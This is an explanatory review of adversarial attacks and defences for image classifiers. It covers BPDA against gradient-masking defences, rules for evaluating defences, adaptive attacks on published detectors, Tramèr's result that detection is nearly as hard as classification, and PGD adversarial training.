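Suppose a pixel has the value 0.40, which rounds to 0, and the network's loss would rise if the rounded pixel got brighter. The true gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it never starts. With BPDA, the attacker brightens the pixel by, say, 0.03 per step. The first three steps take it to 0.49 and don't change the rounded image. The fourth takes it to 0.52, which rounds to 1, so the network receives a white pixel instead of a black one.

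The direction is only a guess, because a slope measured at a black pixel describes the effect of a small change. The rounded pixel jumps to white, and the loss may respond differently over that distance. Athalye and his co-authors found that BPDA often takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients, but that the errors mostly average out.

The attacker keeps the real rounding in the first step because the image has to fool the real defence. In the study, attacks that used the approximation in both steps were much less effective or failed. Keeping the real rounding also distinguishes BPDA from the attack by He and colleagues, who computed their gradients on the unrounded image and only then checked whether the result still worked after rounding.

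The same method works for any step that has a smooth stand-in. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences of 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Digit $k$ of $l$ is 1 if the pixel value $v$ exceeds $k/l$. For the backward pass, the attacker replaces this digit with

$$\min(\max(v - k/l,\, 0),\, 1),$$

which rises steadily once $v$ passes the threshold, instead of jumping.

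### The defences of 2018

The study covered nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Their inventors claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attacks, but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The study's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the inventors had set. The table shows the cases for which the study also gives the originally claimed accuracy.

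| Defence | Images | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

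The attack succeeded only partially against Defense-GAN, which also cleans images with a generative model. It fooled the defence on 45% of MNIST images. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training.

The input transformations are the defence most similar to feature squeezing. Chuan Guo and colleagues tried five: cropping and rescaling the image, reducing its bit depth, compressing it as a JPEG, deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images. They could not break the strongest with white-box attacks, and thought it particularly important that the attacker could not predict the random choices. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with BPDA, cropping and rescaling by averaging over random draws, and the other two with both methods. Their attacks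 always made the classifier output the class they had chosen.

This shows that rounding's lack of a gradient is not enough to protect a network. It does not by itself break the squeezing detector, because Guo and colleagues classified only the transformed image, whereas Xu and colleagues compared it with the original.

### Warning signs and tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

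- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones;
- attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these should be impossible if the attacks work properly. For example, an attacker with white-box access can ignore the extra knowledge and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack cannot do worse than the best black-box attack. The list may not catch every case.

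A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned such observations into a longer set of rules for testing defences. Papernot, the lead inventor of defensive distillation, was a co-author. The rules would have exposed the weaknesses of both defences, though a different rule would have done so in each case.

A defender should state the threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including the perturbation budget. Otherwise nobody can refute the claim that the defence works, and any attack meant to refute it has to stay within the stated limits. Papernot and colleagues set a limit of 112 changed features for defensive distillation, and Carlini and Wagner's modified JSMA broke the defence within that limit. For feature squeezing, a single limit fixed in advance would have avoided much of the dispute over which changes should count. Fixing a limit would not have revealed the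 weakness of either defence.

Within ordinary bounds, the attacker's computing time should not be part of the threat model. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. By this standard, it hardly matters that the adaptive attack on feature squeezing took 20 seconds per image.

A test should attack the whole system, so the attacker's loss should cover every component, including any that transform or reject the input. This rule would have exposed the weakness in feature squeezing, since the successful attack ran the network on the smoothed image as well as the original. It would not have been enough for distillation. JSMA had access to the complete distilled network and still failed, because the probabilities it used were saturated. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell defenders to ask why an attack fails and change it accordingly, which for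 distillation means using the logits instead of the probabilities.

One test is to run the attack with no limit on how much it may change an image. The attacker can then replace the image with one of another class, so a working attack must succeed 100% of the time. Some limits are loose enough to serve the same purpose. If every pixel may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess.

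Papernot and McDaniel tested the fast gradient sign method on distilled networks only up to a perturbation of 0.3. If they had tried 0.5, the attack would probably still have failed on most images, because the method leaves an image unchanged when the gradient is zero, however large the permitted step. Accuracy far above chance at 0.5 would have proved that the attack was flawed.

Detectors also reject some clean images, so an attack that can change an image without limit should evade a detector about as often as clean images pass it. For the MNIST squeezing detector, that is about 96% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack has no limit on distance, yet the detector caught all of its examples. This should have been a sign that the attack's settings were too weak, as Sharma and Chen later confirmed.

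Carlini and colleagues recommend including black-box attacks, such as transferring high-confidence adversarial examples from a similar, undefended network. This test would have exposed distillation's weakness immediately, because such examples fooled the distilled network far more often than JSMA did with full access to it. They also suggest attacks that need no gradient, some of which use only the final label. Defences that use randomness can defeat these gradient-free attacks, so an attack's failure against such a defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

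For feature squeezing, the comparison is less informative, because Xu and colleagues had in effect already run a transfer attack with low-confidence examples. But their results contain a version of the first warning sign. On CIFAR-10, the one-step fast gradient sign method evaded the detector far more often than the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which take thousands of steps. The stronger attacks did worse because they optimised the wrong objective, not because a gradient was missing.

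A test should count a defence as successful on an image only if every attack on that image fails. An average over attacks, such as the overall detection rate for feature squeezing, hides how many images meet that standard. The fast gradient sign method alone fooled the CIFAR-10 network and evaded its detector on 62 of 100 images. Xu and colleagues could have made this check with the data they already had, without running any new attacks.

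Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list to certify a defence. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences do not. A defender also has to rule out every way past a defence, while an attacker has to find only one.

### Why adaptive tests also fail

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, but defences still failed. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from three leading conferences, almost all of which their inventors had tested adaptively, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they reported every defence they selected. They also contacted the inventors, who acknowledged in all but one case that the attacks worked.

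One of the thirteen defences, which came two years after the study of obfuscated gradients, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If the outputs are 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and $k$ is 2, the layer passes on 0.90 and 0.50. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the layer passes on the third instead of the second, and everything computed from the layer's outputs changes abruptly. The gradient does not reflect this abrupt change.

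The tools for breaking these defences already existed. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence and call it adaptive without checking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can be a useful first test, but further testing is needed.

Much of their advice concerns the loss. It should be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack. Minimising only the detection score of feature squeezing would violate this, because a clean image already has a low score. They also advise against unnecessary terms in the loss, since each term needs its own weight and can conflict with the others. The attack that He and colleagues used on feature squeezing follows this advice, since its loss has no separate term for the detection score.

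Tramèr and colleagues also recommend attacking a complicated defence at its weakest component, and trying another search method when gradients help little. They often defeated detectors by choosing a natural image from another class and altering the original image until both produced the same response in one of the network's inner layers, which left the detector little to distinguish them by.

Weak attacks also do harm when a defender trains on them. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under BPDA, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The inventors had trained the encoded network on examples from a weaker attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

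### Preprocessing defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose defences that transform the input, but some test them much more carefully than others. In *Keep It Real*, one of the more thorough evaluations, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed ImageNet photographs, reconstructed them and passed the results to a ResNet50 classifier. They used both JPEG and neural networks trained for compression. Some of these networks are trained to stay close to the original pixels, while others are trained for realism and generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. One model, CRDR, lets the user choose how realistic the result should be.

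The table gives accuracy in percent under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The attacker used either the gradient of the compression step itself (for JPEG, the gradient of a smooth version of it) or BPDA with one of two approximations.

| Compression | Clean images | Its own gradient | BPDA, derivative of 1 | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
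| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. A white-box attack achieved nothing, but BPDA brought accuracy down to about 1%. Even with a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, the white-box attack left accuracy at 77.84%. Räber and colleagues then replaced the gradient with random numbers and got nearly the same result, so the gradient contained no useful information. The table also shows that the choice of approximation matters. An attacker who had tried only a derivative of 1 would have concluded that JPEG kept more than three times as much accuracy as it really did.

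Against the realistic version of CRDR, however, the strongest of these three attacks used the defence's own gradient, as expected when nothing masks the gradient. Accuracy under attack also rose with realism. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes a defence hard to attack.

One reason for caution is that most of the tests used only ten steps. With 400 steps, accuracy for realistic CRDR fell to 19.22%, still well above the 7.68% for the less realistic version. With either version, the loss varied about six times as much around an image as it did without compression, which suggests some masking in both. At 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradient, which is another sign of masking. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, to about 62%. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that were already robust, it made every one of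 them less accurate.

JPEG did better in a robotics experiment. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attacked models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They placed a patch covering about 2% of the image in view of the robot's wrist camera. The attacker may choose any colours inside the patch, so the threat model differs from one that allows only faint changes to the whole picture. Without a defence, the patch made one such model fail at nearly every simulated task it could otherwise do.

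Strong JPEG compression stopped most of these attacks in three of the four groups of tasks, and in the fourth it left success rates of 16% to 21%. When Tae and Lee included the compression in the attacker's optimisation, the success rate rose from 2% to 28.7% at a quality setting of 50 out of 100. They reasonably describe JPEG as a simple mitigation rather than a general defence against adaptive attackers. The compression still prevented most failures, but they report the adaptive attack at only one quality setting, and 28.7% is a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

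Bit-depth reduction has also returned, as part of a malware detector. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, store a file's features with 8, 6 or 4 bits, using fewer bits when the classifier is less certain. They report that attacks succeed 31% to 37% of the time. They list checks against gradient masking, including gradients that pass through the rounding step as in BPDA. Yet they say the defence does especially well against the Carlini-Wagner attack because of "gradient disruption", which is a reason to doubt that the attack tested the defence properly. They also ran that attack with $\kappa=0$, the least confident setting, although Sharma and Chen had shown in 2018 that results depend heavily on this choice.

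The weakest recent tests are no better than those of 2015. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested six transformations, including bit-depth reduction, median filtering and JPEG, on three image classifiers. The only attack was the fast gradient sign method, which was not adapted to the transformations. At the smallest perturbation budget, the best transformation restored the correct class for 52% of attacked images on ResNet50, 26% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are compact networks for phones and cameras, and Mukta and colleagues attribute the poor results to the networks' design.

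Mukta and colleagues argue that a one-step attack is enough for a negative result, because a defence that fails against a weak attacker will fail against a strong one. That is sound as far as it goes, but their figures for EfficientNetB0 look wrong. The smallest attack changed pixels by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about an eighth of one brightness step. Rounding to 4 bits leaves brightness levels 17 steps apart, so the attacked image and the clean one should look almost the same after rounding. Yet the network classified 57% of the rounded clean images correctly and only 0.2% of the rounded attacked ones. They also report the same image quality for EfficientNetB0 at every attack budget, which corresponds to a typical difference of 59% of the full brightness range. They attribute this to the network's internal scaling of its inputs. A scaling error in the experiment could explain both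 results.

Mukta and colleagues propose using the transformations for detection instead, much as feature squeezing does, by rejecting an image if transforming it changes the network's output a lot. But on EfficientNetB0, a 5×5 median filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 44.8 percentage points and restored the correct label to none of the attacked ones, and they say that adversarial outputs stay largely unchanged. If so, the detector would reject clean images and accept adversarial ones. They leave measuring its false alarms and trying to evade it to future work.

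## Is it easier to detect an adversarial example than to classify it correctly?

Detection looks easier than correct classification because a detector only has to flag an attacked image, without recovering what it originally showed. Feature squeezing could therefore detect many examples whose correct class it couldn't restore. Detection also lets a system withhold its answer, so a bank could pass a suspicious cheque to a clerk, and it warns the operator of a possible attack. Many detectors work alongside an existing classifier, which the defender doesn't have to retrain.

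An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an example that fools both the classifier and the detector, as He and colleagues did against feature squeezing and against three detectors combined. How much harder this makes the attack depends on the detector.

### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three learn from adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ranked by how much of the variation between images each explains. Two compare the statistics of clean and adversarial images, and two check whether the network's answer stays the same when the image is blurred or the network is randomly changed.

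Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows all the parameters of the classifier and the detector.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data, and so attacks a substitute.

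They used their own targeted L2 attack throughout. The last column compares the average L2 distance that the perfect-knowledge attacker needed with the distance for an undefended network. The results are for MNIST unless labelled CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% caught | 2.26, up from 2.05 |
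| Second network that sees the image | 98% caught | 2.31, up from 2.05 |
| Second network that sees inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% caught, 28% of clean images rejected | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| PCA of the image | detects attacks on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | evaded |
| Classifier that sees only the main PCA patterns | not tested | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers, first stage | 62% caught, 37% of clean images rejected | not needed |
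| Statistical test on whole sets of images | no attack detected | not needed |
| Density of the last hidden layer | detects attacks on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 3.81, up from 2.05 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% caught (CIFAR-10: 95%) | 3.68, up from 2.05 |
| 3×3 averaging | 80% of low-confidence examples undone | no increase |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. The network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input had detected 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. It detected fewer from the stronger attack, and rejected more than a quarter of the clean images.

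An attacker with perfect knowledge of each detector beat all ten. Averaging was especially easy to beat because it is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, like a convolutional layer, so the attacker can treat it as the first layer of the network.

Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector was one of the two that kept some value. It runs the image through the network 30 times with dropout on and rejects it if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried treating rejection as an extra class, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. It measures disagreement using probabilities, which cause the same trouble here as in other attack losses. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and added up the logit gaps for all of them, so that the attack had to fool every version at once. This succeeded 98% of the time, but the average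 change to the image was 80% larger than on an undefended network.

The other was Feinman and colleagues' density detector, which measures how typical an image's last-layer values are of the class the network has assigned. To evade it on MNIST, an attacker had to make changes large enough for people to begin to notice. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical of their assigned class than the original images did of theirs, so the detector was useless there even against attackers who had not adapted to it.

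The PCA detector shows why results on MNIST can mislead. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed it, had observed that adversarial images rely more than clean images on the last, least important principal components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this for MNIST and traced it to the border of the image. The digits are centred, so the border pixels of a clean image are nearly always exactly black, and an attack that brightens them even slightly is easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, they found no difference between adversarial and clean images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the last components unchanged.

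Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. Examples that an attacker made on a substitute model fooled the extra-class detector 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended network. Examples made to withstand dropout fooled a second dropout network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker allowed 15% more distortion.

MagNet, the detector that Xu and colleagues compared with feature squeezing, uses an extra network to reconstruct each image. It flags the image if the reconstruction is poor or changes the classifier's probabilities. Kaul, Babar and colleagues list MagNet in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) among the methods that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. In their CIFAR-10 tests, where neither attack was adapted to MagNet, it caught 87.9% of examples made with projected gradient descent but only 15.3% of those made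 with the fast gradient sign method.

### The cost of false alarms

A detector that rejects 5% of clean images raises 500 false alarms for every 10,000 clean images. At a minute each, a person would need more than eight hours to check them. Suppose there are also ten adversarial examples and the detector catches nine. Fewer than 2% of its 509 alarms are then real. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% leaves 100 false alarms, and about 8% of alarms are real if the detector still catches nine. It will usually catch fewer, because a threshold that flags fewer clean images also misses more adversarial ones.

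Experiments often hide this problem by using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. With that mixture, a detector that rejects 5% of clean images and catches 90% of adversarial ones is right about 95% of the time when it raises an alarm. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because on the same mixture a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%, the same as one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean images are rejected.

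### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that is equally robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. This result is general, whereas the failures of particular detectors don't show that detection is hard in general.

In the proof, a detector $f$ is a classifier that may also answer $\bot$, meaning "rejected". It fails on an image $x$ with correct class $y$ if

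$$f(x) \neq y \quad \text{or} \quad f(\hat x) \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \le \epsilon .$$

The detector must therefore accept the clean image and classify it correctly. It may reject any altered version within the budget, but it must not accept one and misclassify it. The distance $d$ can be any metric, including L0, L2 and L-infinity. If the detector fails on a share $\beta$ of images, the new classifier fails on at most that share when the attacker is limited to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier also makes no more errors on clean images than the detector does, where rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

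Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier

1. runs the detector on $\hat x$ and returns its class if the detector accepts the image;
2. otherwise searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts;
3. returns the detector's class for that image, or a random class if there is none.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at $\epsilon = 8/255$ in L-infinity, and an attacker changes each pixel by at most 4/255 to produce $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, it must also classify $\hat x$ correctly, because $\hat x$ is within 8/255 of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the second step searches for an accepted image within 4/255 of $\hat x$. This search always succeeds, because $x$ is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but by the triangle inequality that image is within 8/255 of $x$,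 so the detector must give it the correct class too.

Tramèr compares detecting and correctly classifying adversarial examples to detecting and correcting errors in a code. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because changing one or two digits can't turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearest valid message. The clean image corresponds to the valid message, and the attacker's change corresponds to the wrong digits.

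The classifier is impractical because it has too many images to search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to four brightness steps in either direction, there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates. An optimiser could look for an accepted image without trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to find one, because the detector is a complicated function and may accept very few images nearby.

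Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\epsilon/2$ of another image that the classifier labels differently. This again requires an impractical search, and the detector may reject clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance, the two tasks are equally hard.

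### What published detectors would imply

If a detector implies an implausibly robust classifier, the detector is implausible too, even if the classifier would be too slow to run. Tramèr's reason is that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation on each image, and the main limit appears to be training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. A detector with a claimed 90% at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255.

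Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report the failure rate defined above, he bounded the claimed robust accuracy from below by

$$1 - (\text{clean images rejected} + \text{adversarial images missed} + \text{clean images misclassified}),$$

with each term as a share of the images. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known one. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis, for example, implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues had tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they allowed an L2 distance of 8.9. This is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often simply replace one with the other. Their detector's apparent success shows that the attack was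 weak.

Some of the 12 detectors implied only a modest improvement over the best classifier. One ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with the best classifier's 5%, and Feinman and colleagues' detector implied 43%, compared with 36%. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against static attacks. Tramèr treated their results as claims about the strongest possible attack, which some of them may not have intended.

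Feature squeezing is among the 12, with an implied accuracy of 67% on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier. The 67% is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results described earlier, for which the formula above guarantees only about 46%. Whether feature squeezing belongs on the list seems to depend on the attacks and the measure of accuracy used.

Detectors and classifiers with proofs of robustness fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best provable robust accuracy was 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. The figures were 33% and 32% when both budgets were doubled. These results don't depend on the strength of any attack. However, Tramèr notes that the comparison means less for provable defences, because more computation can certainly help to prove robustness.

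### What the theorem leaves open

The factor of two is an advantage for detection, because the proof does not rule out a detector that withstands changes twice as large as a classifier of the same accuracy can. Detection may also take less computation. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is provably too slow under standard cryptographic assumptions, and a fast robust detector for such a task would not contradict the theorem. Tramèr considers an efficient version of his construction implausible, at least with the same approach.

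The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Patch attacks are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels the patch covers, which doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't apply to attacks like the patch in front of a robot's camera.

Finally, the definition of failure counts every adversarial example that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. A detector could fail by this definition and still be useful if the examples were hard enough to find. Defensive distillation made adversarial examples hard to find, but only until attackers changed their loss function.

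### A detector based on prime numbers

In October 2026, Kaul and colleagues proposed a detector with a secret key and accompanying theorems. It compares an image's position in two spaces, one made up of the features that the classifier computes in its inner layers and the other of the image's pixels after rounding based on prime numbers. To round a pixel, the defender multiplies its value by $10^k$, drops the decimals and moves to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With $k=2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

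An attack should move the image towards a different class in the feature space while hardly moving it in the rounded space. To check for this, the detector

1. finds the image's eight nearest neighbours in each space, and relates the image to three cluster centres computed from clean images;
2. measures how much the two spaces disagree about the distances between these points and about their classes, which gives six numbers;
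3. passes the numbers to a small classifier trained on clean and adversarial images.

It uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the spacing of points within one group with the spacing within another, so the two groups don't need to lie in the same space.

The main theorem states that, with high probability, this disagreement differs between a clean image and its altered version by at least

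$$\tau = \Omega(d\,\sigma^2\epsilon^2) - O(R^2),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\sigma$ measures how strongly the features respond to the pixels, and $R$ is the radius of a clean image's neighbourhood in the rounded space. The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ stand for terms that grow at least and at most as fast as the expressions in brackets.

This guarantees much less than the claim that adversarial changes "inevitably create detectable cross-space discrepancies". The paper sets $\tau$ to zero when the formula gives a negative number, and the theorem then guarantees no gap. Kaul and colleagues argue that the first term dominates in high dimensions because it grows with $d$. But their bound on $R$ includes a part that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so $R^2$ may grow just as fast. The theorem also assumes that a change of size $\epsilon$ moves the features by a typical amount, and its probabilities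 are over random images and random perturbations. An adaptive attacker picks an exceptional perturbation, so the theorem gives little protection against such an attack. It also covers only the local neighbours, but the detector needs the cluster centres as well. Accuracy was roughly 65% to 83% with either kind of information alone and 97% to 98% with both.

The role of the primes is also doubtful. At $k=4$, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 39 units, and neighbouring primes in that range are at most 36 apart, so rounding cannot remove even the smallest possible change to a pixel. At $k=8$, rounding moves a pixel by less than a millionth on average, so the image is practically unrounded. Yet accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every $k$ from 3 to 8. In a separate test, the detector scored 94% with primes and 62% with uniform rounding, and Kaul and colleagues take this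 as evidence that the primes are essential. The two results are hard to reconcile, because fine uniform rounding would also leave the image almost unchanged.

The detector labelled more than 95% of images correctly for 12 of 13 static attacks on CIFAR-10, and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. Feature squeezing, one of the baselines, scored between 50% and 88.5%. But Kaul and colleagues used only one of its squeezers, 2×2 median smoothing, and set the threshold to reject 20% of clean training images. Xu and colleagues had combined several squeezers and aimed to reject only 5%.

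Tramèr's test gives a reason for caution about the new detector. Against AutoAttack at 8/255, the detector caught 96.6% of adversarial images, and its other scores imply that it accepted and correctly classified about 91.6% of clean ones. If these results held against every possible attack, its robust accuracy would be at least 88%, which implies that a classifier could reach 88% at 4/255. That is well above the 2021 figure of 79%, though classifiers have since improved.

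Kaul and colleagues did test adaptive attacks. Their attacker knows the whole design except the secret bits, which is a reasonable assumption because a defender can easily replace them. The attacker maximises

$$\text{loss}(x', y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[C(x', x; b)\right],$$

where $C$ measures how far the altered image $x'$ has moved from the original $x$ in both spaces, and $\mathbb{E}_b$ averages over guesses for the secret bits $b$. Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets.

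These attacks probably understate what an attacker can do. The first term favours changing the classifier's answer, which depends on the features, while the penalty discourages changing those features. But the detector accepts clean images of every class, so the features don't have to stay the same. They only have to fit the pixels as they do in some clean image of the wrong class, and an attack could target that image's six numbers directly. The secret bits might not be much of an obstacle, since at $k=4$ they move each pixel by less than one brightness step, and an attacker could ignore the rounding when computing gradients.

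## Does training a model to be robust do better?

Adversarial training has withstood the kind of adaptive attack that broke defensive distillation and feature squeezing, but it does not stop every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best network in a public ranking classifies 73.71% of test images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network scores 0% under the same attacks.

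### Training as a contest

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images $x$ and their correct classes $y$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep that maximum loss low.

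The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the inner maximum for an image is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half for every allowed change, which guarantees that no attack on that image within the budget can succeed. Mądry and colleagues say that, by contrast, it is unclear what defensive distillation and feature squeezing guarantee.

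For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, the iterative attack that appeared in earlier sections. In one training step, the algorithm

1. takes a batch of training images and shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss;
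3. moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge;
4. repeats the second and third steps a fixed number of times;
5. computes the gradient of the loss on the resulting images with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

In symbols, the attack computes

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}_\theta(x^k, y)\right)\right),$$

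where $\Pi$ stands for the return to the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8, measured in the 255 brightness steps. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the random shift takes it to 103. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, it goes to 105 and 107, and then to 108 instead of 109, because 108 is the limit. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel goes back to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have jumped straight from 100 to 92 or 108 without checking the gradient on the way.

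The last step treats the attacked image as fixed, although new weights would also change which image gives the highest loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in the experiments the loss under attack still fell steadily.

### Correcting errors instead of hiding them

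Adversarial training moves the class boundaries, because the network learns from the images it gets wrong. Distillation could inflate the logits without raising its loss, since the loss covered only clean images, most of which the network already classified correctly. In adversarial training, inflated logits raise the loss wherever the attack still succeeds. With two classes, if the wrong class's logit is 1 higher than the right one's on an attacked image, the loss is 1.31. Making all the logits 100 times larger would raise it to 100.

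This works only if the attack finds such images. Training can lower the loss by making the network classify a bad input correctly or by making the attack miss it, and the loss is the same either way. To test how reliable PGD is, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated images, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse inputs. The experiment supports this but cannot rule out a rare input that all the runs missed.

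Robust classification also needs a larger network. An ordinary boundary only has to separate the training images, while a robust one must also avoid cutting through a small box centred on each one. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same class, although they could learn from clean images. Lee and Chung also found far fewer unlearnable training images for large networks.

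### The original result

Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies for their CIFAR-10 network. In the transfer attacks, the attacker makes the adversarial examples on a different network.

| Attack, with a budget of 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's logit gap, 30 steps | 46.8% |
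| PGD transferred from a second robust network | 64.2% |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 86.0% |

These results show none of the signs of gradient masking that the table could reveal. Iterative attacks succeed more often than the single-step attack, and attacks with full access to the model succeed more often than those transferred from another model. Replacing the attack's loss with the logit gap, which was enough to break defensive distillation, makes almost no difference.

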